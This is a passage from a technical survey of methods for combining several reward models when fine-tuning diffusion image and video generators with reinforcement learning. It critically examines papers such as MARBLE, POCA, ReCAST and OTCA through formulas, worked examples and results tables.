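For the last reward in the order, $S(r_{k+1})$ is zero. The method sums the raw scores with these weights and then normalises the total as in ordinary GRPO, so a reward with a larger scale still dominates.

Li and colleagues describe TaRoS as suppressing saturated rewards, but the formula does this weakly at best. A reward usually saturates at a high level, where the first term is large and raises the reward's weight. Only the second term can lower the weight, and it is usually tiny for positive scores. In a group of 16 videos, as in the experiments, a reward whose scores have a standard deviation of a tenth of their mean has $S \approx 0.007$. Even with $\beta = 0.5$, the highest value tested, eliminating that spread would reduce the reward's weight by about a third of a percent.

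Some part of the method still worked slightly better than fixed weights. Li and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, an open video model. Their baseline was DanceGRPO, which they describe as adding the rewards directly. They tried two scorers, VideoAlign and the large general image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The table gives total scores on the VBench benchmark.

| Scorer used for training | Untrained | DanceGRPO | TaRoS |
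|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 79.58 | 79.46 | 79.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 79.58 | 79.72 | 80.56 |

TaRoS led by 0.4 points with one scorer and 0.8 with the other. Switching the scorer from VideoAlign to the large model improved TaRoS by 0.7 points, so the choice of scorer mattered about as much as how its scores were combined. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, TaRoS with the large scorer raised the total from 81.46 to 82.09.

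When VideoAlign's scores for text agreement, motion and visual quality were all used as training rewards, the baseline, DanceGRPO, raised text agreement from −1.91 to −1.17 and motion from 0.291 to 0.302, but visual quality fell from 3.45 to 3.41. TaRoS improved all three, to −0.71, 0.309 and 3.50. On the LAION aesthetic score, which was not a training reward, the two methods were almost level (5.252 for TaRoS and 5.246 for DanceGRPO).

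In a study with 65 raters, 52% of judgments favoured TaRoS on visual quality and 17% favoured the original Wan model. TaRoS led by similar margins on motion and text. The raters didn't compare TaRoS with DanceGRPO, so the study is stronger evidence for training with several rewards than for TaRoS's way of weighting them.

TaRoS's motion score fell from 0.36 to 0.28, below that of the untrained model, when Li and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5, although they call the method robust to its settings. That drop is more than ten times as large as TaRoS's 0.007 lead over DanceGRPO on motion. Either the balance between the rewards still depends on a number that someone has to choose, or the results vary so much between training runs that the lead is not meaningful.

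## Can conflicting rewards be balanced without hand-set weights?

Normalising each reward separately puts the scores on a common scale, but someone still has to choose the weights, even if they choose equal ones. Several methods instead try to find the balance during training. Some compare the directions in which the rewards would change the network's parameters, and others compare images without adding up their scores.

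### Gradient conflict

Each reward has its own gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises that reward fastest. Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their inner product negative. A small step along either gradient then lowers the other reward.

Suppose the gradients of two rewards have lengths 10 and 1 and are 120 degrees apart. Their inner product is 10 × 1 × cos 120° = −5. A step along their sum has an inner product of 100 − 5 = 95 with the long gradient and 1 − 5 = −4 with the short one, so it raises the first reward and lowers the second. If we first scale both gradients to length 1, their sum has an inner product of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with each, and both rewards rise.

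With two rewards, a small step along the sum of their gradients lowers one reward only when the gradients conflict and differ enough in length. With more rewards, several gradients can outweigh one even if all have the same length. For example, if three gradients of length 1 point the same way and a fourth of length 1 is at 120 degrees to them, the inner product of the sum with the fourth is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the step lowers the fourth reward.

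Minimum-norm balancing, a technique from multi-task learning, solves this problem too. It takes the scaled gradients $\hat g_k = g_k/\|g_k\|$ and finds the shortest vector that one can make by averaging them:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_k \alpha_k \hat g_k\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k\alpha_k = 1, \qquad d = \sum_k \alpha_k^*\hat g_k .$$

The inner product of $d$ with every $\hat g_k$ is at least $\|d\|^2$, because otherwise shifting a little weight to $\hat g_k$ would make $d$ shorter. So unless $d$ is zero, a small enough step along it improves every reward. For the two gradients above, the coefficients are both 0.5, and $d$ has an inner product of 0.25 with each scaled gradient. With four rewards, the three that agree share a coefficient of 0.5 and the fourth gets the other 0.5. Adding a copy of an existing reward doesn't change $d$, which is an advantage over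 equal weights when several scorers measure nearly the same thing.

### The Pareto front

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates. In the earlier example of four shop signs, the third image dominates the second because it has the same lettering score and a higher HPS score. The other three images are on the front. The first has the best lettering, the last has the highest HPS score, and the third is a compromise between them.

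The same definition applies to generators, compared by their average rewards. A generator that is not on the front can, in principle, improve all its average rewards at once. For a generator on the front, improving one average reward always lowers another, and the minimum-norm vector $d$ is zero.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on the CLIP score alone and tracked two learned preference scores, HPS and HP. After 200 steps, CLIP had risen by 3.4% and the other two had fallen by less than 0.1%. The conflict appeared later in training. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, but HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%.

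Some apparent conflicts between rewards come from the training method rather than the rewards themselves. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned HunyuanVideo with VideoAlign's scores for text agreement, visual quality and motion, weighted 7:2:1 by hand. A faster version of Flow-GRPO raised text agreement from 1.12 to 1.67 but lowered visual quality from 5.20 to 3.15. With the same weights, DiffusionART raised text agreement to 2.11 and visual quality to 8.97, and also improved motion. Evidently all three scores could improve together from the original model, so Flow-GRPO's loss of visual quality was avoidable.

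### How MARBLE works

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARBLE*, apply minimum-norm balancing to DiffusionNFT, the forward-process method that pulls the network toward good images and pushes it away from bad ones. A full balancing step goes as follows:

1. Generate a batch of images and score them with all $K$ reward models.
2. Compute a separate advantage for each reward, as in per-reward normalisation.
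3. Compute a separate gradient for each reward from the same images.
4. Scale the gradients to length 1 and solve the quadratic program above for the coefficients $\alpha^*$.
5. Multiply $d$ by the average length of the original gradients, which restores a normal step size.
6. Add the gradient of the KL penalty and update the network.

In the example with two gradients, $d$ has length 0.5 and the average length is 5.5, so the reward part of the update has length 2.75.

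Computing a gradient for every reward is slow, so MARBLE does it only once every ten training steps and reuses the coefficients in between. It also smooths the coefficients, adding 70% of the old value to 30% of the new one. Without smoothing, a batch in which no image met the GenEval requirements could reduce the GenEval reward's coefficient to almost zero for the next nine steps.

The steps in between need only one backward pass for all the rewards, because DiffusionNFT's loss is linear in the advantage. For one noisy image, the loss is $r\mathcal{L}^+ + (1-r)\mathcal{L}^-$, where the two squared errors don't depend on the reward, and $r_k = \tfrac12 + A_k/(2A_{\max})$ for reward $k$. Averaging the losses with the coefficients $\alpha_k$ gives

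$$\sum_k \alpha_k\big[r_k\mathcal{L}^+ + (1-r_k)\mathcal{L}^-\big] = \bar r\,\mathcal{L}^+ + (1-\bar r)\,\mathcal{L}^-, \qquad \bar r = \frac12 + \frac{\sum_k\alpha_kA_k}{2A_{\max}} .$$

The constant ½ is unchanged because the coefficients add up to 1. The program can therefore average the advantages first and backpropagate once. This is exact as long as no advantage exceeds the limit $A_{\max}$, which is 5 here. Zhao and colleagues never saw an advantage exceed it.

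However, this shortcut averages the original gradients, not the scaled ones. In the example, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 give half the plain sum, whose inner product with the short gradient is −2. MARBLE therefore guarantees an improvement on every reward only at the full balancing steps. Even there, the optimiser, AdamW, can turn the update away from $d$ because it rescales each parameter's step separately. Between those steps, MARBLE amounts to per-reward normalisation with weights that change every ten steps.

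### The test with five rewards

Zhao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, text accuracy (OCR), PickScore, CLIP and HPSv2. They compared MARBLE with DiffusionNFT trained either on a weighted sum of the five scores or on different rewards in hand-scheduled stages. The last two rows of the table show variants of MARBLE, one that keeps all five coefficients at 0.2 and another that performs a full balancing step every time.

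| Method | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 | 6.15 | 1.16 |
| Hand-scheduled sequence | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.293 | 0.331 | 6.01 | 1.49 |
| MARBLE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 | 6.59 | 1.53 |
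| Equal coefficients | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.272 | 0.346 | 6.55 | 1.45 |
| Full balancing each time | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.267 | 0.301 | 5.89 | 1.17 |

Zhao and colleagues calculated a composite score by standardising each metric across all the models they tested and averaging the values, with UnifiedReward as an eighth metric. MARBLE scores 1.116, far above the weighted sum (0.184) but only slightly above the hand-scheduled sequence (1.015), which does better on PickScore and CLIP. MARBLE clearly saves the work of designing the schedule. It trains at 0.97 times the speed of the weighted sum, or 0.56 times without reusing coefficients, and uses 14% more memory.

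MARBLE comes first on four metrics that Zhao and colleagues describe as held out. One of these is HPSv2.1, but they trained on HPSv2, an earlier version of the same scorer, so MARBLE's score of 0.355 is weak evidence of general improvement. The other three metrics were truly held out, though MARBLE's lead over the sequence is small on two of them (1.53 against 1.49 on ImageReward and 3.52 against 3.49 on UnifiedReward).

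The claim that MARBLE improves all five training rewards also depends on the baseline. The original model's CLIP score was 0.237 without classifier-free guidance and 0.285 with it, so MARBLE's score of 0.286 is a clear improvement only over the model without guidance.

In a blind study, 20 people rated 30 images from each method on a scale from 1 to 5. For image quality, MARBLE averaged 4.41, the sequence 3.58 and the weighted sum 2.79. These differences are larger than most in the automatic scores, but the sample of images is small, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim statistical significance.

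### Is gradient conflict the real problem?

Zhao and colleagues blame the weighted sum's poor results on gradient conflict. They report that the weighted-sum update worked against at least one reward in four of five mini-batches (80%), whereas MARBLE's update never did. MARBLE's result follows from the mathematics, since the minimum-norm vector can't have a negative inner product with any of the gradients used to compute it.

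The "weighted sum" in this measurement also differs from the one in the main comparison. It is the average of the five separate gradients, which by the algebra above is the same as training with equal coefficients. Despite the conflicts, that variant did much better on PickScore, HPSv2.1, aesthetics and ImageReward than the weighted sum of scores. Balancing at every step removes the conflict within each batch, but its results are about as poor as those of the weighted sum of scores. Conflict within a batch is therefore a poor predictor of training results.

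One likely reason is that the gradient from a single batch is noisy. It depends on which images happened to score well, so two rewards can conflict in one batch and agree in the next. Minimum-norm balancing then changes its coefficients in response to chance differences between batches. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the failure of constant balancing to fluctuating coefficients.

Most of MARBLE's gain in image quality seems to come from the separate advantages. With equal coefficients, they raise HPSv2.1 from 0.300 to 0.346 and ImageReward from 1.16 to 1.45, compared with 0.355 and 1.53 for full MARBLE. On GenEval and OCR, however, equal coefficients do worse than the weighted sum, and MARBLE's changing coefficients help. The weighted sum did fairly well on these two rewards and lost mainly on general quality, although the paper argues that adding scores dilutes specialised rewards like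 these. Such a result would be expected if GenEval and OCR, which range from 0 to 1, outweighed scores that vary by hundredths.

During training, GenEval's coefficient often rose to about 0.3, while HPSv2's mostly stayed below 0.2. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as extra emphasis on harder tasks. It may also be that PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP push the model in similar directions and so split the weight among them. They did not test a useful baseline, which would compute advantages separately for each reward but fix GenEval's weight at 0.3. They did try doubling the weights of GenEval and OCR, but in the weighted sum of scores, where these rewards probably had too much influence already, and PickScore fell further, to 21.06.

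MARBLE replaces the reward weights with other settings that someone has to choose. When the smoothing kept only 10% or 30% of the old coefficients, MARBLE did worse than fixed equal coefficients on every metric except GenEval. Refreshing the coefficients every 20 steps instead of every 10 lowered HPSv2.1 from 0.355 to 0.332. The best results also came from a hand-set schedule that switches to equal coefficients for a short stage near the end.

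### Training on non-dominated images

Another approach uses the Pareto front to decide which images to learn from. Parrot (2024), an early example, updates the generator using only the non-dominated images in a batch. *POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to bad images. For each prompt, it generates 16 images and keeps those that no other image dominates and those that dominate no other image. The rest get an advantage of zero.

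POCA removes middling images, which are worse than one image on every reward and better than another on every reward. It tends to keep an image that is excellent on one reward and terrible on another, because such an image is hard to dominate and seldom dominates anything. That is nearly the opposite of removing inconsistent signals, which is how Fan and colleagues describe it. In the shop-sign example, POCA keeps all four images, because the first, third and fourth are non-dominated and the second dominates nothing. The images POCA keeps still need a single advantage each, so the rewards have to be combined anyway.

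Dominance also separates images less well as rewards are added. Among 16 images scored on two unrelated rewards, about 3.4 are non-dominated on average, compared with about 6.5 for three rewards.

Fan and colleagues trained AnyText, a generator specialised in drawing text, using OCR, CLIP and HPS-v2.1 as rewards. The table gives results on English prompts. Sentence accuracy is the share of text lines drawn without mistakes.

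| Training | Sentence accuracy | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.725 | 0.897 | 0.2708 |
| Only non-dominated images, as in Parrot | 0.723 | 0.899 | 0.2710 |
| POCA's selection | 0.738 | 0.900 | 0.2700 |
| POCA's selection, prompts from easy to hard | 0.765 | 0.899 | 0.2694 |
| GRPO, harmonic mean of rewards | 0.740 | 0.903 | 0.2678 |

Parrot's image selection made almost no difference. POCA's selection raised sentence accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and ordering the prompts from easy to hard added another 2.7, so two thirds of the gain came from the ordering rather than from Pareto selection. The harmonic mean, which gives the lowest reward the most influence, did about as well as POCA's selection without discarding any images. HPS fell slightly with POCA, so the full method is not a Pareto improvement over plain GRPO.

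### Moving images toward the front

Ba and colleagues use the front as a target. Before training, their method generates 50 images for each prompt, scores them and stores the scores of the non-dominated ones. During training, it generates new images and trains the model to move their scores toward the stored ones. It uses optimal transport to match new images to targets so that the total squared distance between their lists of scores is as small as possible. The method then backpropagates this distance through the reward models and the last two denoising steps.

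This distance implicitly weights the rewards, because a reward whose scores vary more has more influence on it. For the prompts Ba and colleagues examined, ICT, a reward model for agreement with the prompt, gave scores with standard deviations 100 to 150 times as large as HP's. Without rescaling, ICT almost alone determines which target is closest.

Training started with four rewards: CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o inspected the images for signs of reward hacking and could remove the reward model that seemed responsible. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. From step 800, each image's targets were the images in the current batch that dominated it. Optimal transport adds nothing at this stage, because a single point can be matched to a set of targets in only one way. With equal weights on the targets, the loss pulls the image's scores toward the targets' average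 scores.

Ba and colleagues argue that ordinary training causes reward hacking because it subtracts the rewards from the same constant for every prompt. That can't be the cause, since the constant doesn't affect the gradient. A more plausible benefit of their method is that its loss stops raising a score once the score reaches the target for that prompt.

The table gives the percentage of images from each trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo that scored higher than the original model's image, on each reward and on several at once.

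| Training | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | ICT and HP | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (2:3:2:3 for ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS) | 50.8 | 56.4 | 46.5 | 86.0 | 28.3 | 13.4 |
| HP alone | 52.5 | 90.3 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 36.2 | 13.7 |
| Pareto-guided optimal transport | 56.4 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 61.7 | 48.0 | 17.1 |

Optimal transport's largest gain is on ICT and HP together, but these are the two rewards that remained in training. It improved 17.1% of images on all four rewards at once, compared with 13.4% for the weighted sum. If each reward independently had a 50% chance of improving, the figure would be 6.25%. The weighted sum did better on CLIP and HPS.

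Human raters preferred optimal transport to this weighted sum in 80% of comparisons, but they preferred it to training on HP alone in only 61%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from relying on HP. Ba and colleagues had classified HP and ICT as strong rewards because they predicted human preferences with 88% accuracy, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. HP and ICT both come from the team's earlier work, as does one of the two datasets used to measure accuracy.

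### Who chooses the point on the front?

Dominance rules out the second shop sign but doesn't rank the other three. A shop owner might want the sign with the best lettering, while an illustrator might want the most attractive one. Every training method involves such a choice. MARBLE treats the rewards' directions as equally important, while Ba and colleagues choose nearby targets and let GPT-4o drop rewards. Even the initial list of rewards is a choice, since a quality that no reward measures has a weight of zero.

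Minimum-norm balancing also implies a set of weights. On the Pareto front, the minimum-norm vector is zero, so $\sum_k \alpha_k^* g_k/\|g_k\| = 0$. This is also the condition for the gradient of a weighted sum of rewards to vanish, with weights $w_k = \alpha_k^*/\|g_k\|$. Any point where minimum-norm balancing stops is therefore a stationary point of some weighted sum, though the developers don't know its weights in advance.

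*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the choice easier to understand by converting each reward into an estimated win rate against the original model. For both lettering and aesthetics, a value of 0.8 then means that the image would beat 80% of the original model's images. The method, CaPO, uses the Pareto front to select pairs of images and trains the generator to reproduce the differences in their calibrated rewards. Calibration gives the rewards a common unit, but treating a gain of ten percentage points as equally valuable on every reward is still a judgement. CaPO also trains on images generated in advance, which often slows convergence.

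*Rewarded soups* (2023) postpones the choice until after training. Developers train a separate copy of the model for each reward and then average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_k \lambda_k\theta_k, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k\lambda_k = 1 .$$

Changing $\lambda$ gives a different compromise without further training, so it can be set to suit each user's priorities. The method requires one training run per reward, and averaging good models may not produce a good model. *ParetoSlider* (2026) also aims to give continuous control over a diffusion model's rewards.

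Ba and colleagues tested such averages on their four rewards, but changing the weights hardly changed the results. The share of images that beat the original on HPS stayed between 82% and 85%, even when the copy trained on HPS had a weight of zero. That average combined only the copies trained on ICT and HP and reached 83%, although those copies alone beat the original on HPS just 49% and 57% of the time. This gap is hard to explain, so the test is weak evidence of how much control averaging gives.

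## Should different rewards count at different denoising steps?

Early denoising steps mostly determine an image's composition, and late steps its texture. When training uses several rewards, it might therefore help to give text alignment (and motion, for video) more weight early and visual quality more weight late. Denoising step $n$ of sample $i$ would then get the advantage

$$A_n^i = \sum_k w_{k,n}\, A_k^i ,$$

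where $A_k^i$ is the sample's group-relative advantage on reward $k$. Most methods use the same weight $w_k$ at every step.

In theory, the policy gradient already matches rewards to steps on average, because a reward that a step can't influence adds nothing to that step's expected gradient. Step-dependent weights can still reduce noise. In the earlier two-step generator, let $a_1$ be the text score and $a_2$ the quality score. Leaving the text score out of the second step's credit makes that step's gradient estimate far less noisy without changing its average. But if the quality score were $a_2 + 0.5a_1$, leaving it out of the first step's credit would lower that step's expected gradient from 1.5 to 1. The hypothesis therefore relies on the rewards depending on different enough steps for the lower noise to outweigh the bias.

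### Which steps matter for which reward?

There is fairly good evidence that rewards for content depend on early steps. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) reports that layers adapted in early steps align the semantic content with the reward, while those adapted in late steps change fine detail. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) confined noise and updates to the first 10 of 20 steps when training a video generator on reasoning tasks. This cut training latency by about 40% and preserved task performance.

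The evidence that visual quality depends on late steps is weaker. *CoCA* (2025) scored the predicted clean image throughout denoising and found that the image's aesthetic score rises at first and then levels off, so late steps add little to it. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) nonetheless changes its reward function from stage to stage and does not use preference scores in the noisiest stage, where it considers them unreliable.

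*Timestep Weighting* compared rewards at different noise levels using forward-process training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. Rewards for car-like content worked best with strong emphasis on high noise, and a reward for matching edge patterns worked best with less. But even the edge reward did best with a weight near $t^2$ on the velocity loss, which counts an error 81 times as much at $t = 0.9$ as at $t = 0.1$. A reward for images resembling a handwritten seven behaved more like the edge reward, although it concerns content. The paper suggests that the best emphasis depends on both what the reward measures and how far the model is from the rewarded behaviour.

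*ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) measured how seven rewards change with noise level on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The researchers took images from a stronger generator, GPT Image 1.5, added noise at every level of the schedule, and had Stable Diffusion finish each noisy image 16 times. With less noise, more of the better image survives, so the average reward tends to rise. They recorded how much the logarithm of this average rose from each noise level to the next cleaner one.

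GenEval, OCR and ImageReward rose mostly during the early, noisy steps, while CLIP, HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score rose almost evenly throughout. These curves support giving object composition and lettering more weight early, but not giving visual quality more weight late.

### When early training harms text alignment

In *Semantic-First*, Wang (2026) found that training on early denoising steps reduced text alignment, whereas the simple version of the hypothesis predicts an improvement. Wang trained FLUX to give images a requested mood, with half the reward for the mood and half for CLIP similarity to the prompt. Each run confined noise and updates to four of 25 steps. The CLIP score (multiplied by 100) was 29.3 before this training, 26.4 after training on the first four steps, and 29.5 after training on four late steps.

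Annotators found the main subject missing or replaced in 16.7% of images before fine-tuning, 30% after early training and 2.7% after late training. Early training reduced the mood error slightly more when measured with the scorer used as the reward, but late training was slightly more accurate when measured with an independent model.

In one example, early training added a traveller to the foreground of a mountain landscape. The mood reward probably changed the scene because early steps were able to change it, so these results don't show that text alignment depends on late steps. If so, leaving the mood reward out of the early steps while keeping the CLIP reward in them should keep images closer to the prompt. Wang used the same mix of rewards in every run and so didn't test this.

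### Training with a different mix at each noise level

ReCAST changes the mix of rewards across noise levels. To set the weights, it divides each reward's gains by their average and takes the exponential. It then rescales the results until each reward's weights add up to a budget set by the developer and every noise level has the same total weight.

Suppose there are two equally weighted rewards and two noise levels. OCR has normalised gains of 1.5 at the noisy level and 0.5 at the clean one, while PickScore has gains of 1 at both. OCR then gets 62% of its weight at the noisy level, and PickScore gets 62% of its weight at the clean one. PickScore's weight shifts toward the clean level only because OCR takes a larger share at the noisy level.

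Chen and colleagues tested these weights with DiffusionNFT, where a step is a noise level in the training loss. They used CLIP, HPSv2, PickScore and either OCR or GenEval as training rewards, with five sets of budgets and three random seeds. The table gives averages, and its PickScore values are on a different scale from those in earlier tables. ImageReward and HPSv3 were not training rewards.

| Score | OCR runs, constant mix | OCR runs, ReCAST | GenEval runs, constant mix | GenEval runs, ReCAST |
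|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR or GenEval | 0.893 | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| CLIP | 0.313 | 0.320 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| HPSv2 | 0.288 | 0.303 | 0.313 | 0.312 |
| PickScore | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.911 | 0.908 |
| ImageReward | 1.422 | 1.482 | 1.198 | 1.289 |
| HPSv3 | 12.74 | 13.14 | 8.02 | 8.58 |

In the OCR runs, ReCAST beat the constant mix on PickScore in all 15 comparisons but on OCR in only nine, although OCR is the reward whose timing it changed most. This may be because ReCAST adds raw scores. If OCR varies more than the other scores, it dominates a constant mix at every step, and shifting its weight toward the noisier steps gives the other rewards more influence at the rest. Normalising each reward separately might then help just as much, but Chen and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

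In the GenEval runs, training rewards were tied. ReCAST averaged higher on all four held-out scores, but it was ahead in only nine or ten of the 15 comparisons on each, and its HPSv3 score stayed below the untrained model's 9.19. The 15 comparisons aren't independent, because runs with the same seed and method start from a shared checkpoint. ReCAST is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but it shows only a modest benefit and doesn't establish the cause.

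### Multi-GRPO

*Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit to individual steps and normalises each reward separately, but keeps the mix of rewards the same across steps. It generates images in a tree and passes credit from them back to earlier states, much as BranchGRPO does. The default tree starts with eight branches, splits each in three at the second denoising step and each of those in two at the fourth, which gives 48 images. All the splits come early because late ones produce nearly identical images.

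The first experiment tested the tree on its own by training FLUX on PickScore. Flow-GRPO scored 23.65, or 24.02 with twice as many images. The tree scored 24.24 according to the main paper and 24.64 according to the supplement, so its lead over the larger Flow-GRPO run is either 0.22 or 0.62. For the same number of images, the tree needed 25 network evaluations, while Flow-GRPO needed 36.

To test training on several rewards, Lyu and colleagues built a dataset of prompts that ask for particular words in a particular colour. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text accuracy, text colour and PickScore. Flow-GRPO used the sum of the three rewards. Multi-GRPO averaged three normalised advantages, one for each reward, and a variant summed them instead.

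| Training | Text colour | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO, not divided by three | 0.984 | 0.955 | 23.78 |

Most of the improvement in PickScore came from normalising the rewards separately. Raising PickScore's weight in the plain sum to 4, 7 or 10 also improved it, but made text accuracy and colour worse.

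The last row shows that the size of the advantages matters too. If the three rewards are uncorrelated, their normalised advantages have a standard deviation of 0.58 when averaged and 1.73 when added, compared with 1 for Flow-GRPO. The rewards therefore have a different weight relative to the KL penalty in each of the three trained models, so the comparison with Flow-GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

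Moving the splits later, to the third and seventh steps, lowered text accuracy from 0.938 to 0.903, but text colour only from 0.952 to 0.945 and PickScore from 23.31 to 23.17. This fits ReCAST's finding that OCR depends strongly on early steps, though the later tree also branched differently, splitting in two first and in three second. Multi-GRPO does not use these differences, because it keeps each reward's weight the same at every depth.

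### Does OTCA change the mix?

*Learning to Credit the Right Steps* presents Objective-aware Trajectory Credit Assignment (OTCA) as a way to choose both how much each step counts and which rewards matter most there. Its advantage for step $n$ of sample $i$ is

$$\tilde A_n^i = w_n^i \sum_k c_k^i A_k^i .$$

The reward coefficient $c_k^i$ has an index for the sample but none for the step, and the pseudocode in the appendix also computes the coefficients once per sample. The mix of rewards is therefore constant along the trajectory, although OTCA can make a whole step count more or less. The paper claims that the mix adapts to the stage of denoising, but its algorithm doesn't do this.

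The step weight comes from the cosine similarity between the half-finished encoded image and the finished one. If $S_n$ is the similarity before step $n$ and $S_{n+1}$ the similarity after it, the weight is

$$w_n = \frac{\max(0,\, S_{n+1}-S_n)+\varepsilon}{\sum_m \big[\max(0,\, S_{m+1}-S_m)+\varepsilon\big]},$$

with a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid weights of zero. A step that brings the state closer to the finished image gets more credit, whether or not the image is good.

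Most of this similarity follows from the noise schedule. If the finished image and the noise are unrelated and equally large, the mixing formula gives a similarity of about

$$S(t) = \frac{1-t}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2}} .$$

With ten equal steps, the weights are then between 0.11 and 0.16 for each of the first six steps and fall to 0.006 for the last, regardless of the image. Weights from real trajectories will differ somewhat from these values. The implementation also sets a minimum weight of 0.5, presumably on a scale where the average is 1, which reduces the differences between steps.

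OTCA validates its weights by decoding the intermediate states of 511 trajectories and comparing the rise in similarity with the rise in reward, which gives a correlation of 0.91. But the decoded states still contain noise, so both quantities rise as the noise disappears. The test shows that they follow a similar schedule, but not that the weights identify which steps were good in a particular trajectory. It also doesn't separate the rewards, so it can't show that different rewards depend on different steps.

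### What OTCA's coefficients do

The coefficients come from a version of minimum-norm balancing, which looks for the shortest average of the rewards' gradients. For a single sample, all these gradients point along the same line, since each is the sample's log-probability gradient multiplied by one advantage. OTCA therefore replaces the gradients with the advantages and solves

$$\min_{c}\Big(\sum_k c_k A_k\Big)^2, \qquad c_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k c_k = 1 .$$

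The result is the value closest to zero in the range from the sample's lowest advantage to its highest. If some advantages are positive and others negative, the result is zero and the sample contributes nothing to the update.

Solving the problem separately for each sample loses the main benefit of balancing gradients over a whole batch. Suppose two images have advantages of (1.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 1.2) on two rewards, and their log-probability gradients are equally long and at right angles. Reinforcing both images raises both rewards, because each reward gains more from one image than it loses from the other. But OTCA's basic rule gives both images an advantage of zero, so it reinforces neither. The per-sample method therefore doesn't guarantee a Pareto-stationary result, meaning one where no small change improves every reward.

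The developers recognise that the rule is too cautious and add an exploration term with strength $\lambda$. Writing $z$ for the combined advantage, the method now minimises $z^2 - \lambda z$, and the solution is

$$z = \operatorname{clip}\!\Big(\frac{\lambda}{2},\ \min_k A_k,\ \max_k A_k\Big).$$

The strength lies between 0 and 1 if the advantages have a positive sum, and it is zero otherwise.

If a sample has advantages of 1.2, −0.4 and 0.1 on three rewards, and the strength is 0.76, the combined advantage is 0.38. The solver gives the first reward a coefficient of about 0.25, the third about 0.75, and the second, the only one on which the sample did badly, zero. If the signs are reversed, the advantages of −1.2, 0.4 and −0.1 have a negative sum, so $\lambda = 0$ and the combined advantage is zero. A plain average would have given 0.3 and −0.3 in the two cases.

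A sample with both positive and negative advantages can therefore never get a negative combined advantage. For example, the update never discourages a video with terrible motion if its text alignment is slightly above average. When all the advantages are negative, only the one closest to zero counts, so −2, −1.5 and −0.1 combine to −0.1.

The exploration strength also adapts less than the paper's description suggests. For samples with a positive sum, it is $\lambda = \tanh(e)$, where $e$ is a trajectory's weighted similarity gain divided by the standard deviation of that gain within the group. The paper describes $e$ as how far a trajectory deviates from the group average, but the formula doesn't subtract the average. If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean gain, $e$ is about 5 for a typical trajectory and $\lambda$ is almost exactly 1. The strength of 0.76 in the example requires a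 standard deviation equal to the gain. Most samples with a positive sum and advantages of both signs therefore probably get a combined advantage near 0.5, or their highest advantage if that is lower.

### OTCA's results

The image experiments trained FLUX on CLIP, the LAION aesthetic score and HPS-v2.1, and held out PickScore and ImageReward. The last two rows use only one part of OTCA.

| Training | CLIP | Aesthetics | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
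|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.268 | 6.25 | 0.299 | 22.66 | 1.100 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.262 | 6.89 | 0.302 | 22.70 | 1.017 |
| ViPO | 0.272 | 6.78 | 0.303 | 22.69 | 1.113 |
| OTCA | 0.307 | 6.60 | 0.323 | 22.97 | 1.200 |
| Step weights only | 0.271 | 6.33 | 0.310 | 22.87 | 1.262 |
| Reward coefficients only | 0.279 | 6.21 | 0.305 | 22.64 | 1.125 |

OTCA beats DanceGRPO on every score except aesthetics. However, adding the reward coefficients to the step weights lowered ImageReward, one of the two held-out scores. The coefficients alone left aesthetics and PickScore slightly below the model before fine-tuning. The baseline also looks weak, since DanceGRPO barely raised HPS-v2.1 here but reached 0.343 in its original experiments, which trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP.

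For video, the developers trained the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.2 on VideoAlign's three scores. The model's total VBench score was 81.26 before training, 81.31 after DanceGRPO and 82.01 after OTCA. Most of OTCA's lead over DanceGRPO came from the semantic score (75.19 against 73.31), and the quality scores differed less (83.72 against 83.31). The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, and it lists the video group size as 32 in one place and 8 in another. The results are some evidence for OTCA as a whole, but not for using different rewards at different steps, which OTCA doesn't do.

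### A direct test

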